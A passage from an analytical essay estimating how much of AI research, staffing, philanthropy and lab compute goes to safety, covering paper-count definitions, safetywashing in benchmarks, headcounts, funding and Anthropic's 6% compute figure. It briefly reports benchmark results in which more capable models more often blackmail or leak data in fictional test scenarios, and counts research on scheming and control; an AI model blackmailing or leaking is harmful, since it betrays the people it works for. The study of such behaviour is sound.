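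### How much the definition matters

Silva and Oduro's data also show how the share changes when the definition changes and the set of papers stays the same.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| All safety of highly capable AI except adversarial robustness | 2,055 | 3.0% |
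| All safety of highly capable AI | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus fairness | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus fairness and privacy | 4,936 | 7.1% |
| The same, plus all other AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The figures for safety's share range from 0.04% to 9.2%, a factor of about 230, so a writer could choose one that makes safety look neglected or well covered. The 0.04% figure is too low even for research on catastrophe, because each paper counts toward only one main topic. A study that examined a model's internal computations for signs of deception would probably count as interpretability.

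Leaving out adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it) barely changes the total in the table, because Silva and Oduro had already put most robustness research in a separate class, "reliability". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety and ethics as largely parallel fields, one concerned with deceptive AI and extinction and the other with present harms, but their safety category also includes robustness. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and put only 27% (about 510) in their own safety class. They put another 31% in reliability, so counting reliability as safety would raise the number to about 1,100. The two teams agreed much more about ethics, with 81% of papers staying in that class.

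Choosing a definition also means judging which harms matter. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because companies use it in their safety policies, but they strongly object to it. They argue that it treats catastrophe as safety and racism as mere "bias". None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Their objection is reasonable if the question is whether researchers neglect the harms of AI in general. The narrow count is more relevant to the claim that AI leads to catastrophe by default, because making a hiring tool fairer does little to prevent a loss of control.

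### How the mix of topics has changed

Among the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, interpretability and related work fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025. A group of topics that mostly involve attacking, defending, testing and constraining models grew from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, fell from 18% to 0.6%.

These changes look less dramatic in absolute numbers. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, about 19 of them on interpretability and 6 on agent foundations. By 2025, interpretability had grown to roughly 420 papers and agent foundations to 8. Researchers kept working on both topics, but work on attacks and defences grew much faster, from about 6 papers to about 770.

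The count of three conferences gives a different history, with adversarial robustness as the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is probably because Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety research but attacks on image classifiers as reliability research. A researcher who switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore adds to the safety count without doing any more work on robustness. Some of the growth in safety research since 2022 probably comes from such switches.

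Both counts found very little conference research on some of the topics that worry pessimists most. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences, 34 were mainly about scheming and deception, and 9 were about control, meaning ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Only 5 were about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them.

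Research on how people use AI also has gaps. Strauss and colleagues found that papers on topics such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and copyright made up just 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most of the work on bias to academics. The keyword search may well have missed some papers here too, but the gap fits the pattern of companies preferring research that improves a product to research that might reveal a liability.

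### Safety scores that rise with capability

A paper can also count as safety research without making AI safer than it would have been anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with their general knowledge and reasoning. Across dozens of models, many of the safety scores closely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. They called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

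Suppose a test of truthfulness consists of hard factual questions. A larger model will score higher because it can answer more of them, even if it is just as likely to lie as a smaller one. A company could then advertise its latest model as the most truthful yet without having worked on honesty. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research by goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability.

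The improvement may still be real, since a model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers by mistake. Safetywashing misrepresents the cause of the improvement. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, the fault it measures tends to shrink by default, and a higher score isn't evidence of safety effort. The case for dedicated safety work is stronger for faults that stay the same or get worse as capability rises.

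Some faults do seem to get worse as models become more knowledgeable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It used rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

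Even on a single benchmark, the link with capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and judges whether each one is unsafe. The benchmark's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16.

The usual score on R-Judge, called F1, has a worse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that calls everything unsafe catches all of them, and because 52.7% of the records really are unsafe, it is right 52.7% of the time. Its score is therefore

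2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, even though the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

Wang and colleagues also found that the same 18 models ranked differently on three agent-safety benchmarks. The small model Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between refusing a harmful task and failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent, which is roughly the opposite of safetywashing, where capability gains are presented as safety progress.

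The benchmarks in that comparison were meant to test different things, so their results didn't have to agree. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, found a similar problem among those described as measuring the same kind of safety. They often rank models differently, whereas benchmarks described as measuring the same capability mostly rank models alike. This counts against the idea that all safety benchmarks really measure capability, since they should then agree with one another. It also means that a model that scores as safer on one benchmark may not do so on another. About 94% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers rely on automated measurements, so weaknesses in such tests could affect a large part of the count.

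### How much of this work would have happened anyway?

Researchers would have written some of these papers even if the dedicated safety field had never existed. Nobody can observe which ones, but funding and affiliations provide a clue. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such ties. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be obtained had them, about 16%. Safety papers made up 8.3% of everything the conferences accepted in 2026, and those with ties to the dedicated field made up about 1.3%.

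Some of the other 84% may also have owed something to the field. The team estimates that its search missed around a tenth of affiliations, and a university researcher with no link to a safety organisation may still be working on a problem that such an organisation made popular. The count could also overstate the field's influence, because the list includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which would do some of this research for commercial reasons.

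Commercial motives are much stronger for some safety topics than for others. Companies need models that follow instructions and resist jailbreaks, and Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful. About half of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data (1,071 of 2,182) are on topics with an obvious commercial use: alignment training, red-teaming, safeguards and adversarial robustness. Research on scheming or agent foundations has much less commercial use, and very few of the papers are about it.

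A commercial use doesn't guarantee that companies would do the work well or share it. Anthropic dropped useful safety training from Mythos 5 because its own tests showed hardly any benefit. But commercial use does make the rise from 0.3% to 8.3% weaker evidence for the value of a dedicated field. The jump from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024 came soon after chatbots became popular, and research on language models grew almost tenfold between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO. Many researchers may have moved into safety mainly because they had moved into language models.

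Whether to count safety research that would have happened anyway depends on what the count is for. All of it matters for predicting how AI will go on its present course. But for deciding whether another million dollars of grants would help, it is more useful to know how much research such grants cause, which is probably well below what the headline share suggests.

### What a count of papers misses

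Companies do much safety research that never reaches a conference, and even more capabilities research that they never publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure safety's share of research at three companies by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

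That surprising result may be due to how the analysis counted posts. In the comments on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis left out. If 30 of the 86 posts were about safety, for example, adding another 30 from that blog would raise the share from 35% to 52%. The analysis also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

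Another commenter's more basic objection was that frontier labs hardly ever publish the work that makes their best models more capable. If a lab had 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and published 8 of the first and 12 of the second, safety would be 40% of its publications but 10% of its research. Google DeepMind's share is even harder to interpret because the company also publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its language models. Secrecy may also be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

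The conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of the work on control and model organisms appears. The counts therefore probably understate research on catastrophic risk in particular. Much of the best evidence about how current models behave comes from company reports.

Papers also differ enormously in influence. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with the equivalent of 64 generative AI papers of all kinds and Carnegie Mellon University with 878, but OpenAI's had slightly more citations in total. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, so if safety made up 2% of articles, it would receive about 3.5% of citations. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and a widely cited paper on jailbreaks may do less to prevent a disaster than a rarely cited one on monitoring.

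The number of papers is also becoming a worse measure of how much work went into them. ICLR and ICML accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025 and nearly 12,000 in 2026, a rise of about 70%. AI is probably part of the reason, since it can now write code, run experiments and draft text. Silva and Oduro used Claude to find related work, edit their paper and help check their code, and they used other models to classify the 69,290 papers.

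Part of the rise in safety's share from 6.1% in 2025 to 8.3% in 2026 may have come from AI speeding up safety research more than other research, rather than from more people working on safety. Some safety research is unusually easy to automate. To test a new jailbreak, a researcher may need little more than access to a chatbot and a program that scores its answers, whereas a study of how AI advice affects hospital patients still takes months.

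## How many people work on AI safety, and how much money is spent on it?

A headcount is a useful check on the paper counts, because AI can help the same number of researchers write more papers. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety, counting two people who each spend half their time on it as one. About 600 did technical research, and 500 did other work such as policy and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

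McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations. He checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on AI safety. His list had 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, most of them very small. The largest technical entries included Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30.

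Readers soon pointed out errors, some of which made the count too high. One group appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, which would leave about six people. Other institutes on the list that study AI and society in general were probably overcounted in the same way.

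Other errors had made the count too low. McAleese had counted 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The researcher also noticed that the count left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations and used them as a stand-in for the field.

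Another reader tried to estimate the total undercount from past revisions. McAleese's older figures implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his newer ones implied more than 100. If his next revision raises the 2025 figure similarly, the true number could be 50–100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200. But part of the earlier revision came from a change of method. The newer model applies each organisation's present staff count to every past year of its existence, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded.

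The growth since 2022 is also uncertain, because the newer list includes groups that the older one missed. But some of the growth is real, since groups that started in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the roughly 600 technical staff.

### Safety staff at the leading companies

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe would probably fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4%, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

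McAleese counted only 105 people at the first three companies, including both technical and governance staff, and none at xAI. If Olson's figure and the rest of McAleese's list are right, the field had nearly 1,400 people. They disagree most about OpenAI, where McAleese put the number at 25 and Olson put it at about 200.

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the two counts. McAleese counted teams that seemed to work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judging largely by their publications. He could easily have left out someone who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes but never publishes, while Olson could have included them. Mentat fairly objects that Olson doesn't specify what her percentage measures. Her total may still be closer to the number of people whose job is safety in some sense, and McAleese's to the number who publish research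 on it.

The total number of employees has also changed quickly. Anthropic alone had 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Unless its safety teams have grown just as fast, they make up a smaller share of its staff than they did in any earlier count.

It's harder to say how many people work on capabilities. The other 10,600 or so employees in Olson's count include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If between a third and two-thirds of them work on making models more capable, the four companies had about 3,500 to 7,100 capabilities staff, or roughly 9 to 19 for each person on safety. That fraction is a guess, but even counting all of them as capabilities staff gives a ratio of only about 28 to one.

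That is far below Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 estimate of 300 to one. He compared about 300 safety researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, a number he extrapolated from attendance at a large conference. Most of those 100,000 were not building frontier models, and many worked on problems such as reading medical scans. His ratio therefore shows how small AI safety was within machine learning as a whole. The lower ratio is more relevant to whether safety can keep up with capabilities, because it describes the companies whose models cause the most concern.

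### Safety teams that companies have closed

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, which Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) calls the second dedicated safety team OpenAI had dissolved in under two years.

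That number would be three if AGI Readiness were included, or one if Mission Alignment were left out. Mission Alignment wasn't a research team like Superalignment, since its job was largely to explain the company's mission to its own staff and the public. OpenAI also moved the team's members to other work instead of dismissing them.

Intelligibberish proposes judging how seriously companies take safety by how long their safety teams last. This is a poor measure by itself, because a company that never forms a safety team can't dissolve one. xAI, which had two or three safety staff by Olson's count, would easily pass. But closing a team does some damage that a headcount doesn't show, even if everyone stays. People who join product teams take on product deadlines, and nobody is left whose only responsibility is the original problem.

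Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in the same month, warning that "the world is in peril". His departure may be evidence about morale, but it reduced the company's safety staff by only one person.

Safety groups outside the companies have also closed or changed focus. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, shut in 2024. In the same year MIRI largely gave up technical research for advocacy, so in McAleese's data it leaves the technical list but stays on the non-technical one. These losses are small compared with the number of people in new groups, but they matter more for particular subjects, since MIRI had been one of the few places that worked on agent foundations.

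### What philanthropists give

Most charitable money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

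A funding commitment can cover several years of spending. Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may be misaligned, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. Together these commitments come to $138 million, or about $58 million a year. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will probably take a while to spend that much because it has to hire people first.

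More money doesn't produce a matching increase in research either. Dividing $1 billion by McAleese's 1,100 people gives about $900,000 each. Some of the money will pay for computing power and some for higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving encourages so that its grantees can compete for talent. Some will be spent on hiring people from other safety jobs, such as Irving, who was previously chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Coefficient considers staff time its main constraint and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

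It is also preparing for new donors, partly because people at AI companies are becoming very rich, but it doesn't know how much those donors will give. Nolan cites reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If people who want to fund safety own 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, their shares are worth $15 billion, or 15 years of Coefficient's current giving. But the value of those shares depends on the continued success of the company whose technology worries them.

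### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The largest potential donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to Granted AI.

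The OpenAI Foundation has since given far more. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, the foundation approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and has paid out several hundred million. Much of this is for causes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The foundation's first science programme, on diseases such as Alzheimer's, began with $100 million (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits, listed in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

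The OpenAI Foundation's closest programme to AI safety is called AI resilience, which Blockchain News puts at $130 million. That figure also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation says the model safety part covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Adding the foundation's full $1 billion to Coefficient's figure would therefore roughly double the apparent total for safety, although the foundation probably adds less than $130 million.

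The OpenAI Foundation could give far more. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't legally a private foundation, but 5% of its $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. An eighth of that would match everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. To raise the money, the foundation would have to sell or borrow against OpenAI shares, and it would then be funding critics and testers of the company its wealth comes from.

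OpenAI itself has separately pledged $1 billion to help American hospitals, utilities and other essential services defend themselves against hackers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes this as AI tools, training and technical help. The pledge could prevent a lot of harm from AI, but it doesn't fund alignment research. It may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion if the company values free use of its models at the price customers pay.

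### What governments and companies spend

Governments spend less than the big philanthropists, as far as public figures show. Britain put an initial £100 million into the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024. Even so, McAleese lists the British institute as the largest employer of technical safety researchers, with another 25 people working on governance. He lists 50 people working on governance at the European Union's AI Office.

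The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which makes grants to researchers elsewhere. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the fund has more than £27 million and has supported 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. When it announced the grant, OpenAI argued for independent research that tries approaches different from its own. Adding the fund to OpenAI's donations would count that £5.6 million twice.

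Companies rarely report what they spend on their own safety work, but Olson's headcount allows a rough estimate. Assuming each of the 373 people she counted costs $1 million a year in salary, shares and overheads, the total is $373 million, about as much as Coefficient committed in 2025. This leaves out computing power, which could easily cost more than the people. Adding Coefficient's commitments gives about $724 million for 2025, which also leaves out governments and smaller donors. The true figure could well be over $1 billion.

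All these estimates depend on what counts as safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's share-sale document, gives its public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who took that literally could count the whole company as a safety project. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI. On that reading, most of Anthropic's research budget would count as capabilities spending.

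### What capabilities cost

Spending on capabilities is much larger than spending on safety, but people often add together company costs that should be kept separate: data centres, research and training, and answering customers' questions. Epoch AI separated the last two for three companies in 2025.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
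| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | | 27% | 15% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they sold shares. Anthropic's figures are less certain because Epoch derived them from press reports of the company's projections. For example, Epoch calculated the $2.7 billion cost of serving customers from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%.

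Serving customers makes the next model more capable only through the revenue and data it brings in, so I leave its cost out of capabilities spending. For Anthropic in 2025, the lowest reasonable figure is then the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute. If all staff and other costs were also for research, the figure would be $7 billion. Both figures include whatever Anthropic spent on safety research, which would have to be subtracted for an exact comparison.

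The company has since grown so fast that those numbers are already small by comparison. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and had an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs, including the cost of serving customers, were about $17 billion. The filing's net loss of $80.7 billion doesn't measure spending because, as Nolan explains, $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares.

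OpenAI spent more in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

Adding Microsoft's spending on data centres to OpenAI's spending counts some of the same chips twice, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft help cover their cost. Data centres also last for years and do much work unrelated to training AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres and their equipment. Spread over five years of use, that is about $80 billion a year.

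Spending commitments are even easier to misuse. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, though the company had only $131 billion on hand. An 800-to-one ratio between those commitments and $1 billion of safety grants would be misleading, because the commitments cover many years of future purchases and the grants cover one year.

### Ratios from 12 to one to 10,000 to one

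The highest ratio people cite is that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. The original source of this claim is hard to trace. If capabilities spending is $100 billion, the ratio is 10,000 to one when safety spending is $10 million, about 330 to one when it is $300 million, and 100 to one when it is $1 billion.

Ten million dollars was a reasonable estimate of spending on AI safety in about 2017. It is now far too low, since Coefficient approved that much for a single new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The figure could still be right for something narrower, such as one government's grants, but then the ratio doesn't describe the world's total effort. One funder alone committed roughly $300 million in 2025. A billion dollars is a fair guess for everyone's safety spending that year, but is too low for 2026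 if Coefficient meets its target.

The choice of capabilities figure matters about as much.

| Safety spending | Capabilities spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's 2025 commitments, $351 million | Anthropic's research compute in 2025, $4.1 billion | 12 to 1 |
| The same, plus an estimated $373 million for company safety staff | All costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, $43.7 billion | 60 to 1 |
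| Coefficient's 2025 commitments, $351 million | All costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, $43.7 billion | 125 to 1 |
| Coefficient's 2025 commitments, $351 million | Four technology companies' capital investment in 2025, about $400 billion | 1,140 to 1 |

The first ratio makes safety look better funded than it is, because it compares the field's main funder with only part of one company's budget. The last makes safety look worse funded than it is, because it compares one funder with spending on data centers that also run office software and recommend videos. A ratio of around 50 or 100 to one seems the most defensible for 2025. Including only the research share of the companies' costs would lower it, and including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs would raise it.

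None of these ratios shows by itself that safety gets too few resources. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, while a lot of safety research takes very few, so the two would cost very different amounts even if society valued them equally. This is partly why the ratio of people is much lower than the ratio of money.

### Is the gap closing?

If Coefficient's commitments reach $1 billion in 2026, they will have grown about sixfold since 2024 and by a factor of about 2.8 since 2025. Anthropic's total costs are growing faster than that 2025 to 2026 rate. If they continue at the rate of the first half of the year, they will reach about $34 billion in 2026, 3.5 times the 2025 figure. Some of that growth is the cost of serving many more customers, so research spending may be growing more slowly. Philanthropy may therefore be keeping pace with Anthropic's research spending,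 but it is falling behind the company's total costs even in an exceptional year for grants.

Safety funding has grown relative to data-centre investment. Early in 2026, the same four technology companies planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, about 1.6 times the 2025 figure. Coefficient's commitments would grow faster, so the companies would invest about $650 for every dollar it commits, down from about $1,140.

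In absolute terms, the gap between safety spending and Anthropic's total costs grew from about $9 billion to about $33 billion, and the gap between safety spending and data centre spending grew from about $400 billion to about $650 billion. This was almost inevitable. If capabilities spending is $100 billion and grows by 40%, it rises by $40 billion, so safety spending of $1 billion would have to grow to $41 billion to stop the gap from widening. Safety spending as a proportion of capabilities spending is a more useful measure of whether safety is keeping up.

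The number of technical safety staff has probably fallen relative to the number of capabilities staff. McAleese found that technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. A reader estimated that capabilities staff were growing by 30–40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If safety staff grew by 21% a year and capabilities staff by 35% for five years, the number of capabilities staff per safety researcher would rise by nearly three-quarters.

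Both growth rates are unreliable. OpenAI's new employees include a large sales force, and McAleese's method overstates the size of past safety teams and so understates their growth. His count also predates most of Coefficient's recent grants. If Redwood, Resolution and the other recipients hire as fast as their budgets allow, the number of safety researchers could soon grow much faster than 21% a year. But they will recruit partly from frontier labs, and a safety researcher who moves from Anthropic to a nonprofit doesn't increase the total.

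## How much of AI companies' computing power goes to safety?

Safety research takes computing power as well as staff. A researcher might want to train fifty small models in slightly different ways and compare how often each one lies. If she has to wait two months for the chips, she gets very little research done in that time, but a count of safety staff still includes her in full.

AI companies now also use compute for much of the work people used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Running an experiment took almost no human time but still required chips. By this account, people still choose the problems, but the speed of research depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets the results.

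By August, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic got this figure by using Claude to study how staff carried out a sample of tasks and a separate Claude model to grade the results.

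The trend has some outside support. According to AP's summary (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic in October and concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

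About 30,000 AI agents were active at once on a single internal platform at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's figures. If a tenth of them were working on safety, those 3,000 agents would be about twice the number of people in the whole field, by the higher of the earlier estimates. The tenth is only an illustration, and an agent isn't equivalent to a full-time researcher, but counting only people now misses a lot of the research.

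### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its existing compute, over four years, to the problem its Superalignment team was working on. It didn't explain how it would measure this. The promise could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or very little until the last one.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20%. His sources said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that month that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

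OpenAI closed the team less than a year into the four-year period, so it could say that most of the compute was still to come. It could also have spent the compute on alignment elsewhere in the company. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to either.

The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that OpenAI's spending on compute has been roughly tripling each year. If its computing power grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 0.7% (20% ÷ 27) of the total three years later. A promise of 2% of each year's compute would soon have provided more computing power.

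### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety research. Safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only research that AI was carrying out.

Anthropic used a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to label the work. According to IT之家, the company considers 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that made models both safer and more capable. It also excludes the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, such as the filters that would have blocked the hacking in July.

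Leaving out work that improves both safety and capability could greatly lower a lab's reported safety share. If a lab uses 6% of its research compute on pure safety work and another 20% on work that improves both, it can honestly report either 6% or 26%. The alignment environments that Anthropic used on some versions of Mythos 5, for example, are hard to classify because they are meant to make the model behave better but are part of the same reinforcement learning that makes it better at its job.

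If the total includes AI-driven work, that work can't have used more than about half of the research compute, because 12% of half is already the 6% of all research compute that went to safety. If it used a quarter, safety got only 4% of the other three-quarters. The difference is probably due to large training runs, which use many chips and mostly serve to make models more capable.

Training runs make a single week an unreliable sample of how much compute goes to safety. If a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 50 to train its next model and 6 for safety work, safety's share is 6%. When the training run ends and its chips sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises to 12%, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

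Anthropic also cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute could support considerably more than 6% of the researchers.

But researchers also choose projects to suit the chips they can get. A team without enough compute to retrain a large model ten times will study small models instead, and its managers may then conclude that safety work doesn't need much compute. The share of compute that safety teams use doesn't show how much they asked for and didn't get, which would be more informative. Fortune's sources described unmet requests of this kind at OpenAI.

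The figure is still valuable. Before Anthropic published it, as 박정환 points out, outsiders had no way to check how much of the frontier labs' resources went to safety research. And 6% is low for a company known for its concern about safety, so I doubt Anthropic chose its methods to flatter itself.

### What 6% of research compute amounts to

AI companies also use compute to answer customers' questions, so safety research gets less than 6% of the total. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs, research and training compute made up 42% and compute for customers made up 28%. Research and training therefore accounted for 60% of the money spent on compute (42 ÷ 70). If the split was the same in July 2026, safety research got 6% of that 60%, or 3.6% of the company's compute.

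The real share may be lower, because Anthropic's business grew very fast in 2026 and serving customers probably used a larger share of its compute. If research fell to 40% of compute, safety research got 2.4% of the total.

Even so, the sums are large. Josh You estimates Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. Between 2.4% and 3.6% of $40 billion is roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the entire field in 2026.

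That calculation assumes that one week in July was typical and that safety's share of the spending matches its share of the chips. But it suggests that the usual comparisons of money leave out one of the largest parts of safety spending, since they rarely include the compute that labs give their own safety teams. With 6% of its research compute going to safety, Anthropic used about 16 units on other research for each unit on safety. That is a much lower ratio than the 50 or 100 to one that seemed reasonable for money. Other labs may well give safety a smaller share.

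### What counts as capabilities work?

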